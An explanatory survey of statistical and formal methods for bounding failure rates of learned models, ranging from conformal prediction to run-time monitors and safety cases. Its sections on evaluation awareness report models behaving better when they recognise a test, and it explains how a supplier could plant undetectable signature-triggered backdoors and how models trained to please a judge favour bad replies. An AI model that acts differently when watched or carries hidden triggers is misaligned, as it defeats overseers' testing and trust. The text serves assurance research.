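### Giving calibration cases different weights

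Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, while the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to it by giving each calibration case x the weight

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in calibration

In the photograph example, each night photograph gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each day photograph 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The threshold is then the score at or below which the calibration photographs hold 90% of the total weight, which includes the new photograph's weight. This restores 90% coverage, but with less precision. The effective number of cases, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², is 500 here for 1,000 calibration photographs.

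The developer must know the weights, and calibration must have included every kind of input that users send. If users start sending photographs of snow and the calibration set could not have contained any, a snow photograph has infinite weight and the method has to return every label.

Because nobody can write down the probability of a prompt, Lin and colleagues turned each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and trained a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones. The classifier gives each calibration prompt a probability p of being new, and the prompt's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). The method needs a batch of new prompts but not their answers.

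One test of weighted conformal prediction used 16 language models and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model while making the prediction sets only modestly larger. Some pairs still fell short. The theorem allows for this by subtracting a total variation term from the guaranteed coverage, but developers cannot calculate that term without the correct answers to the new questions.

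Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, studied a simpler change, in which the groups stay the same and only their shares vary. They took photographs from 26 groups and tested 100 random mixtures, many of them dominated by a few groups. With a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction fell short on some mixtures. Always using the threshold for the hardest group was safe but made the sets much too cautious. Their method trains a second classifier to estimate the share λₖ of each group k, then picks the lowest threshold q for which

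Σ λₖ · mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 0.95

nₖ is the number of calibration photographs from group k, and mₖ(q) is the number of those that score at most q. This method reached the target on all 100 mixtures. The proof for its least demanding version requires the estimated shares to be right on average in each mixture. Without group labels, Wang and colleagues instead used the 10% of calibration photographs most similar to each new photograph, and this reached the target on most mixtures. No mixture contained a group missing from the calibration photographs.

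### Data that arrive in sequence

Demand for electricity changes with the weather and from year to year, and each hour resembles the one before. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch. They kept it close to the target by giving recent cases more weight. The developer fixes these weights in advance and does not need to know how the data will change. If the cases are independent but their distribution drifts, the loss of coverage is at most

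Σ wᵢ · 2dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between calibration case i and the new case. Suppose the distribution moves by 0.0005 with each case. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases, the bound allows a loss of 50 percentage points. If each case instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the next, the bound is about 10 points, because a case from 100 steps ago then has little more than a third of the newest one's influence. The true drift is usually unknown, so the formula explains why the method works but seldom gives a figure that a developer can promise.

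Gibbs and Candès proposed an adaptive method in 2021 that makes no assumption about how the data change. It replaces the target miss rate a with an adjustable rate aₜ and updates it after each prediction:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. When the rate is below 0, the method returns every answer and cannot miss. When it is above 1, it returns an empty set and must miss. The rate therefore stays between about 0 and 1, and adding up the updates shows that after T predictions the observed miss rate is within 0.91/(0.01·T) of the target. After 10,000 predictions, that is less than one percentage point.

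This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the data, but only on average over time, so the method can miss many times in a row before it corrects itself. It also needs the true answer after each prediction. An electricity company can provide this because it soon learns the actual demand, but a chatbot company rarely finds out whether an answer was right.

| Method | What the developer must know or observe | What remains uncertain |
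|---|---|---|
| Weights for covariate shift | How much more common each input has become | Whether the answers to the same inputs have changed |
| Group classifier | Calibration cases from every group; good estimates of the new shares | New groups |
| More weight on recent cases | Labels for recent cases | The size of the drift |
| Adaptive method | The true answer after each prediction | Coverage over any short period |

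Dependence between cases can also make a test misleading, even when the long-run failure rate is as expected. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on 1% of them. If failures are independent, it will have about ten a day. If they all come from one supplier's faulty data feed, it could have none for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The long-run rate is 1% in both cases, but a test confined to the first 99 days would find no failures in 99,000 requests. As with several questions about one document, the tester should treat this as a sample of 99 days rather than 99,000 requests.

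### The same model with different settings

Companies often change how they run a model without retraining it. They may quantise it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or change its temperature, which controls how strongly it favours its most likely answers. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated prediction sets for eight small language models under each of 12 combinations of these settings, aiming for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. They then tested each calibration on the models running with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5.

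| Questions | Same settings | Average of the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

These are averages over the eight models, and the last column uses each model's own worst setting. On MMLU-Pro, the sets could miss the correct answer about half the time, even though the trained model and the source of the questions had not changed.

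Changing a model's temperature after calibration can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the second option is correct, and the calibrated set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The correct option drops out of the set, although the order of the options hasn't changed. The calibration scores and the new scores come from different distributions, so the argument about ranks fails, as it does when the inputs change.

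The effect was hard to predict. On a fourth set of questions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, and some setting changes raised coverage. Pooling calibration cases from all 12 combinations gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro, because a pooled threshold is right for the average of the settings, not for each one. Calibrating each combination separately and using the most cautious threshold restored the target in nearly every case, but this method made the sets larger and covers only settings the developer has listed.

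A service may also pass some requests to a different model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safeguard flagged a prompt, and recorded the switch only in a log. Developers who sent the same prompts directly to Anthropic's API got a refusal. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Claude Fable 5 alone or the service as customers would use it. Either choice gives a valid failure rate, but one describes the model and the other describes the service.

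### Inputs that someone chose

Suppose a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million. An attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can send it every time, so that every request causes a failure. A bound from a random test still holds for ordinary prompts, but it barely limits the attacker's failure rate, because the total variation distance between the distributions of ordinary prompts and the attacker's prompts is close to 1. Testers can sample known attacks instead, as Jawad and colleagues did for guardrails, but attackers can change their methods after seeing the defence.

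*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest supplier can hide failures from every practical test. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The company can sell this service to applicants.

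The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether certain small details of the application form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it runs the original classifier. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The bank's error bound therefore still holds for ordinary applicants, but it does not apply to applicants who bought an alteration to their application.

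A second construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The supplier follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, and assumes that no fast program can solve certain mathematical problems. It does not show that a supplier can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

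The result also limits verifiers. Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers, and a supplier can make backdoored versions that no fast program can distinguish from them. A sound verifier never proves the backdoored versions robust. If it is also fast, it can hardly ever prove the original classifiers robust either, because its results would then distinguish the two. But when a verifier proves that no change of up to 2/255 alters the label of an image, the proof rules out any backdoor that works by such a change to that image.

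A customer can try to remove a backdoor without finding it. The customer can have the supplier prove that it followed the agreed training procedure with random numbers the customer chose, but this takes much more computation and does not work if the customer relies on the supplier to design the procedure. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows how large the supplier's alterations are, but a supplier who knows about the noise can plan for it.

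### Tests that developers use more than once

The Clopper-Pearson formula assumes that the system was fixed before the tester drew the cases. If developers change the system after seeing its results, the new version depends on those cases, and its score on them can improve even if it does no better on new ones.

A developer can exploit this even by guessing at random. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and the organisers report only each entry's score. The developer submits 101 entries of random guesses, reverses every answer in any entry that scored below 50%, and combines the entries by majority vote. By luck, each adjusted entry is right on about 51.3% of the test questions, and the vote is right on about 60%. The formula would then give 95% confidence that the vote's error rate is at most 43%, but its error rate on new questions is 50%.

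The union bound can correct for this if it counts every system the developer might have ended up with. There are 2¹⁰¹ ways to reverse or keep the 101 entries, so Hoeffding's margin grows from 3.9 to 19 percentage points, and the upper bound on the error rate becomes 59%, which is correct but useless. Revealing less about the results keeps the margin smaller. A developer who gets only ten pass-or-fail verdicts, and has no other access to the test, can end up with at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different systems, which gives a margin of 7 points.

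The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to keep a separate set of cases for one final test. After release, each update based on the results of that test needs new cases. A public benchmark is a poor source of new cases because its questions and answers may already be in the model's training data.

### Judges that make mistakes

Besides testing their method on photographs, Wang and colleagues tested whether it could detect false answers from Llama 3 8B when the mix of trivia and mathematics questions changed. The share of false answers it detected varied less than with ordinary conformal prediction. But GPT-4o labelled the answers as true or false, so its labelling errors affect this result.

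People can correct for such errors by labelling a random sample. Suppose a judge flags 5% of 100,000 replies as failures, and people check 1,000 of those replies:

| | People: failure | People: valid |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 30 | 20 |
| Judge: valid | 8 | 942 |

In the sample, the judge flags 50 replies but people find only 38 failures, so the judge's rate is 1.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 5% gives 3.8%. This correction, a simple case of prediction-powered inference, is right on average however poor the judge is, if the people are right. It saves little work in this example, because the standard error is 0.53 points, compared with 0.60 using only the 1,000 human labels. It saves more when the judge rarely disagrees with people.

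Another correction reuses the judge's known error rates on new data. If the judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of valid replies, and it flags a share q overall, the true failure rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here s = 30/38 = 79% and f = 20/962 = 2.1%. If the judge flags 8% of replies the next month, the estimated failure rate is 7.7%. But people found only 38 failures, so a 95% interval for s runs from about 63% to 90%. The uncertainty in s alone gives a range of 6.7% to 9.7% for the failure rate.

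The second method also assumes that s and f stay the same. They may change if the company has since trained its model to satisfy the judge, because this training can favour bad replies that the judge accepts. People would then have to label a new sample.

### Models that recognise a test

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising an evaluation, mentioning it in written reasoning and acting on that recognition. The measured failure rate changes only if the model acts on it.

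There is strong evidence that models can distinguish evaluations from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The transcripts of real use came from public sources, so they may differ from a company's actual traffic.

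These figures imply a large total variation distance. If two distributions are a distance d apart, no classifier can distinguish them with an AUROC above 1 − (1 − d)²/2. An AUROC of 0.89 therefore requires d to be at least 0.53. If a model failed on 1% of the evaluation transcripts, the total variation bound could not rule out a failure rate above 50% on the other kind. The true rate could be far lower, because much of the distance may come from harmless differences in subject and style, and the models may behave the same way on both kinds of transcript.

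If a model does not mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it has not recognised the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six open models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the activations hardly predicted which replies would show it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain programming convention more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the convention more often in tests than in ordinary use, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Because they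 trained the models to behave differently in tests, the experiment does not show how often such a difference arises in ordinary models.

Other experiments changed a model's activations to make it more or less aware of being tested. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, Anthropic suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This suggests its good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, although suppressing those features may have had other effects.

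Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. Testers therefore cannot correct a measured failure rate by always adjusting it in the same direction.

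The error depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it treats a case as a test. Suppose a model treats 80% of test cases and 10% of real requests as tests, and fails on 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 5% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, and the rate in use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%. If the model failed on 1% of cases whether or not it treated them as tests, both rates would be 1%. *EvalDetectBench* measures only how well models tell tests from real requests, so it does not give the failure rates.

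A result for one version of a model also doesn't guarantee the same result for the next. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often an open model mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a case where an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

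A model with fixed weights can react only to its input. If testers draw real requests at random and include the same instructions, tools and conversation history, nothing in the input distinguishes the test from real use, so the bound holds even for a model that would behave differently if it could detect testing. This works for common tasks once a service has users, but not for situations that testers have to stage, such as a chance to sabotage a company's files. Before release, there are no real cases to use instead. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that activations in Llama 3.3 70B already marked existing safety evaluations as tests.

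## How can proof, sampling and run-time checks be combined?

Proofs can cover inputs that an attacker chooses, but they are hard to produce for large networks. A bound from test cases works for a network of any size, but it doesn't cover inputs chosen to make the network fail. Randomised smoothing avoids both limits for one property, the stability of a classifier's label.

### A vote over noisy copies

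Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the original classifier on the noisy copies and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can alter the image without changing that label.

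Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives the leading label to a noisy copy with probability at least pA. The vote then gives the same label to every image closer than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could turn one value from 0 to 1, or shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

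Altering the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that any classifier must give each label about as often in one as in the other. Cohen and colleagues showed that in the worst case the leading label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, an alteration of length 1 lowers it from 99% to 63% at worst, so the label still wins the vote. This bound holds for classifiers of any size or design.

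Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. The only randomness is in the noise, which the tester draws, so the confidence level holds for any image, including one from an attacker. But the certified radius grows slowly with the number of copies. With σ = 0.5, it is at most 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, and a million copies would raise this limit only to 2.2.

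The certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system has to decide from a limited number of noisy copies and abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, one such system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to force an abstention.

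Cohen and colleagues' results for 500 ImageNet photographs show how much accuracy the method costs:

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying each photograph took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that certifies nearly ten times as fast as the standard one, with higher certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The method calculates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network near the image.

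*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing needs thousands of runs per image and that an error rate of even 0.1% is too high for security. The objection about running time is strong, but the one about errors is weaker, because a tester can lower the error rate without shrinking the radius much. When all 100,000 copies agree, reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and applies this to models with a billion parameters.

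### From sampled images to new ones

A certificate for one photograph tells us nothing about the next. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, draw a large random sample and record two numbers for each image: the classifier's confidence score, and the distance to the nearest altered image that gets a different label. For any score κ, they then take the shortest distance ρ among the sampled images that score at least κ. If at least a share p of all images reach that score, then with probability 1 − δ over the sample,

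P(a different label closer than ρ | score at least κ) < ε/p

With ε = 0.0001, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1% and the method needs 989,534 images, regardless of the number of pixels, labels or weights. A tester who fixed one pair of κ and ρ in advance would need only about 46,000. The larger sample makes the bound hold for every such pair at once, so the tester can choose κ after seeing the results.

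The strength of the guarantee depends on how the distances are measured. For two networks that classify handwritten digits, Blohm and colleagues used bound propagation, which gives a proved minimum distance. For two that classify small photographs, the larger with 9.5 million parameters, they used only an attack that searches for a nearby image with a different label. The attack can miss a closer one, so those results limit only how often this attack succeeds, and a better attack might succeed more often.

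The guarantee agreed with the results on separate test images in 211 of 230 trials. With δ = 0.01, we would expect at most two or three failures, but there were 19. Some of these failures may be due to chance in the test images, but Blohm and colleagues also drew their samples by adding noise to a limited set of images, which is not the same as drawing new ones. If the total variation distance Λ between the two distributions is known, their theorem can account for the difference by replacing the bound with (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ). For the settings above, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a distance of 0.005 makes it useless.

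### Verifiers that sample

For networks too large for exact verification, some verifiers use conformal prediction instead of a proof. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. The method starts with one image and a set of allowed alterations, such as darkening some of the bright pixels. It runs the network on 4,000 randomly altered copies of the image and encloses the outputs in a convex shape. It then uses another 8,000 copies to measure how far outputs fall outside the shape, and enlarges the shape accordingly. With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged shape contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of random alterations. A pixel counts as robust if its label has the highest score everywhere in the shape.

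This took 6 to 18 minutes on average for networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. A simpler version with 99% coverage handled a network with 66 million parameters.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that includes a related method. The team tested it on TinyYOLO, an object detector, with three properties chosen at random from a benchmark of 72. Using 9,230 samples per property, the tool reported within about two minutes each that all three held, with 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence. Plain sampling would work as well for a single yes-or-no property, since about 6,900 random alterations without a violation give the same guarantee. The advantage of the conformal method is that it produces a set of outputs, on which the developer can check many properties together.

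Neither method protects against an attacker, who looks for the worst alteration instead of drawing one at random. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 pixel changes, each between −1 and 1. For 99.9% of random alterations, the total lies within about 190 of zero, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker can set every change to 1, which makes the total 10,000.

### A proved region and a log of inputs

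*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses proof to bound the probability that a network's output is safe when its inputs come from a known distribution. The method divides the input space and proves some parts safe and others unsafe. If the safe parts have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe parts 1%, the output is safe with a probability between 97% and 99%. Because this range is proved, it needs no confidence level, but the method requires the exact input distribution.

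When nobody knows the distribution, a log of past inputs can take its place. Suppose a verifier has proved that a learned controller keeps a drone stable from every flight state in a region R. The company's log contains the state at the moment the controller took over in each of three million flights, and all of them lie in R. By the rule of three, with 95% confidence, at most one flight in a million starts outside R. Since

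P(unstable) ≤ P(outside R) + P(unstable and inside R)

and the proof makes the last term zero, at most one flight in a million becomes unstable. Nobody has to label the logged states or test the drone from them. A program only has to compare a few numbers with the limits of R.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The developers fixed R before they looked at the log. If they stretched it to fit, they need a new log.
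- The logged states are independent draws from the same source as future ones. Three million readings from a few hundred flights would be much weaker evidence, and a new delivery route could shift the distribution.
- The sensors are accurate enough that a state recorded inside R really was inside.
- The verifier is sound, and its models of the controller and of the drone's motion match the real ones.

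The proof also helps if some flights start outside R. Suppose 1% do, and the company makes 3,000 test flights from such states without a failure. Then at most 0.1% of flights from those states fail. Multiplying 1% by 0.1% gives at most one failure in 100,000 flights overall, with about 90% confidence. Without the proof, the company would need about 230,000 test flights for the same result.

For some properties, the developers could get the same bound from the log without a proof. If the property is that the controller never requests more than full power, they can run the controller on the three million states in the log and check that there are no violations. With a proof, however, the bound depends only on how often inputs leave R. The mix of inputs inside R can change completely, or an attacker can choose among them, without causing a violation.

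This argument works best when a system has few inputs, as the drone and the aircraft networks do. For photographs, a region made of small boxes around known images would be almost useless, because hardly any new photograph would fall inside a box.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A program can also check during a flight whether the drone is still in R, and switch to another controller if it is about to leave. Engineers call this run-time assurance. *GURU* (2026) traces the standard design, the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts for learned systems: an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the aim is to limit the learned controller's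 authority instead of proving that it behaves well.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent harm. For example, a warehouse robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs up to 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must trigger braking at 2.2 metres. The proof uses only this arithmetic and holds whatever the learned controller does, provided that a separate mechanism enforces the speed limit and the sensors detect the obstacle.

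Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, has a similarly simple fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

A cautious monitor lets the learned controller act freely only where engineers have proved that the safe controller can recover. That region is often smaller than the region where it actually can, so the monitor restricts the learned controller more than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a design for mobile robots that enlarges the proved region by providing several safe controllers and calculating their regions as conditions change. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

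### The cost of missed dangers and false alarms

Real monitors make mistakes, and the fallback can fail too. The total probability of harm is at most

P(danger) · P(missed | danger) + P(alarm) · P(fallback fails | alarm)

An alarm that comes too late counts as a miss. Suppose a learned controller gets into danger on one trip in 1,000, and the fallback fails once in 10,000 alarms. The table gives the bound for different monitors:

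| Dangers missed | False alarms, share of safe trips | Harm per million trips, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 1,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 15 |
| 1% | 26.5% | 37 |
| 5% | 5% | 55 |

Here, when false alarms rise to 26.5%, they contribute more to the risk than missed dangers do, because each one exposes the passengers to a fallback that sometimes fails. False alarms would cause only delay if the fallback never failed.

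That increase comes from *RESCUE* (2026), which tests monitors for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. One monitor, set to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, averaged 26.5% in the test. Another gave alarms too late for stopping to save much time.

Frequent checking makes false alarms more common. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent steps in a trip, it would raise at least one on 99% of trips. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the probability of any false alarm over a whole trip. Its monitor checks for evidence against a learned "barrier", a function that is supposed to show that the system stays within safe states. The guarantee doesn't limit how many real dangers the monitor misses.

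*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does bound the probability of a miss, by

δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV

where δ is the target, |A| is the number of faults in the calibration data, and TV is the total variation distance between those faults and the ones in use. Faults are rare, so collecting them is slow. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of dangers, testers need about 300 dangerous situations without a miss. At one danger per 1,000 trips, this takes around 300,000 trips.

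Testers can save time by staging dangerous situations, but they have to show that these resemble real ones. They also cannot assume that the monitor and the controller fail independently. If both use the same camera, glare could make both fail at once. *GURU* mentions the same concern in nuclear plants, where a software fault affects every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs.

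### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its usual form. A top-level claim rests on more specific claims, each claim rests on evidence, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. For the drone, the top claim might be that at most one flight in a million becomes unstable:

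| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller is stable from every state in R | A proof that a separate program has checked | An error in the model of the drone's motion |
| At most one flight in a million starts outside R | The log of three million flights | A new route or a different sensor |
| The deployed software matches the verified network | Fixed arithmetic; comparison tests | An update to the software or hardware |

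The argument depends on all three of its claims. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the top claim could have up to a 15% chance of being unsupported, even though one of the three pieces of evidence is a proof. Assessors often have to judge these chances themselves. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that run-time monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, while a numerical safety case needs the probability of failure.

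Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, recommend statistical guarantees at two levels, one for the learned component and one for the whole system, including how the component's errors affect the rest. They think it unlikely that any learned component will be free of faults.

Lee and colleagues explain why the classical form of safety case is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list every hazard in advance. Evaluators may have no right answer to compare outputs with, and then have to argue that the system is no worse than the one it replaces. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that wrote the safety case. Lee and colleagues therefore propose templates that link claims to continuing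 tests. This keeps the argument up to date, but the safety case will still miss any dangerous ability that the tests cannot detect.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation guidance treats a learned component as one part of a documented development process. In a 2020 project with the company Daedalean, EASA helped adapt the traditional V-shaped process, which runs from requirements to code and back through testing, into a W shape with added steps for data, training and checking the trained model. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance on "learning assurance", the planned and systematic actions that show developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are still developing a joint process standard, according to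 *GURU*.

The EU AI Act is less specific about methods. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, suppliers will have to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and state their accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no general limit on failure rates and does not require a proof, so a supplier could use a sample-based bound but would still have to justify the threshold.

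*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current methods of quantitative and formal verification cannot give strong assurances about how the most capable general-purpose models behave, though further research may change this. It describes proofs as more promising for the code that AI systems write, the software around a model, and measures that contain the model. The document followed a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes.

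The document also cites a principle from cybernetics that guarantees are generally possible only if a control system is at least as complex as the system it controls. The warehouse robot is an exception. Its monitor is far simpler than the network it overrides because the harm it must prevent depends only on one distance and one speed. The principle is more convincing for an AI agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account, because the agent can do harm in many ways and has no action like braking that is always safe.

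Progress since 2025 has been uneven in the way the document suggests. AI agents have become much better at proving programs correct, but Tumlin and colleagues' verifier, released in September 2026, does not yet handle attention layers or models that generate text one token at a time.
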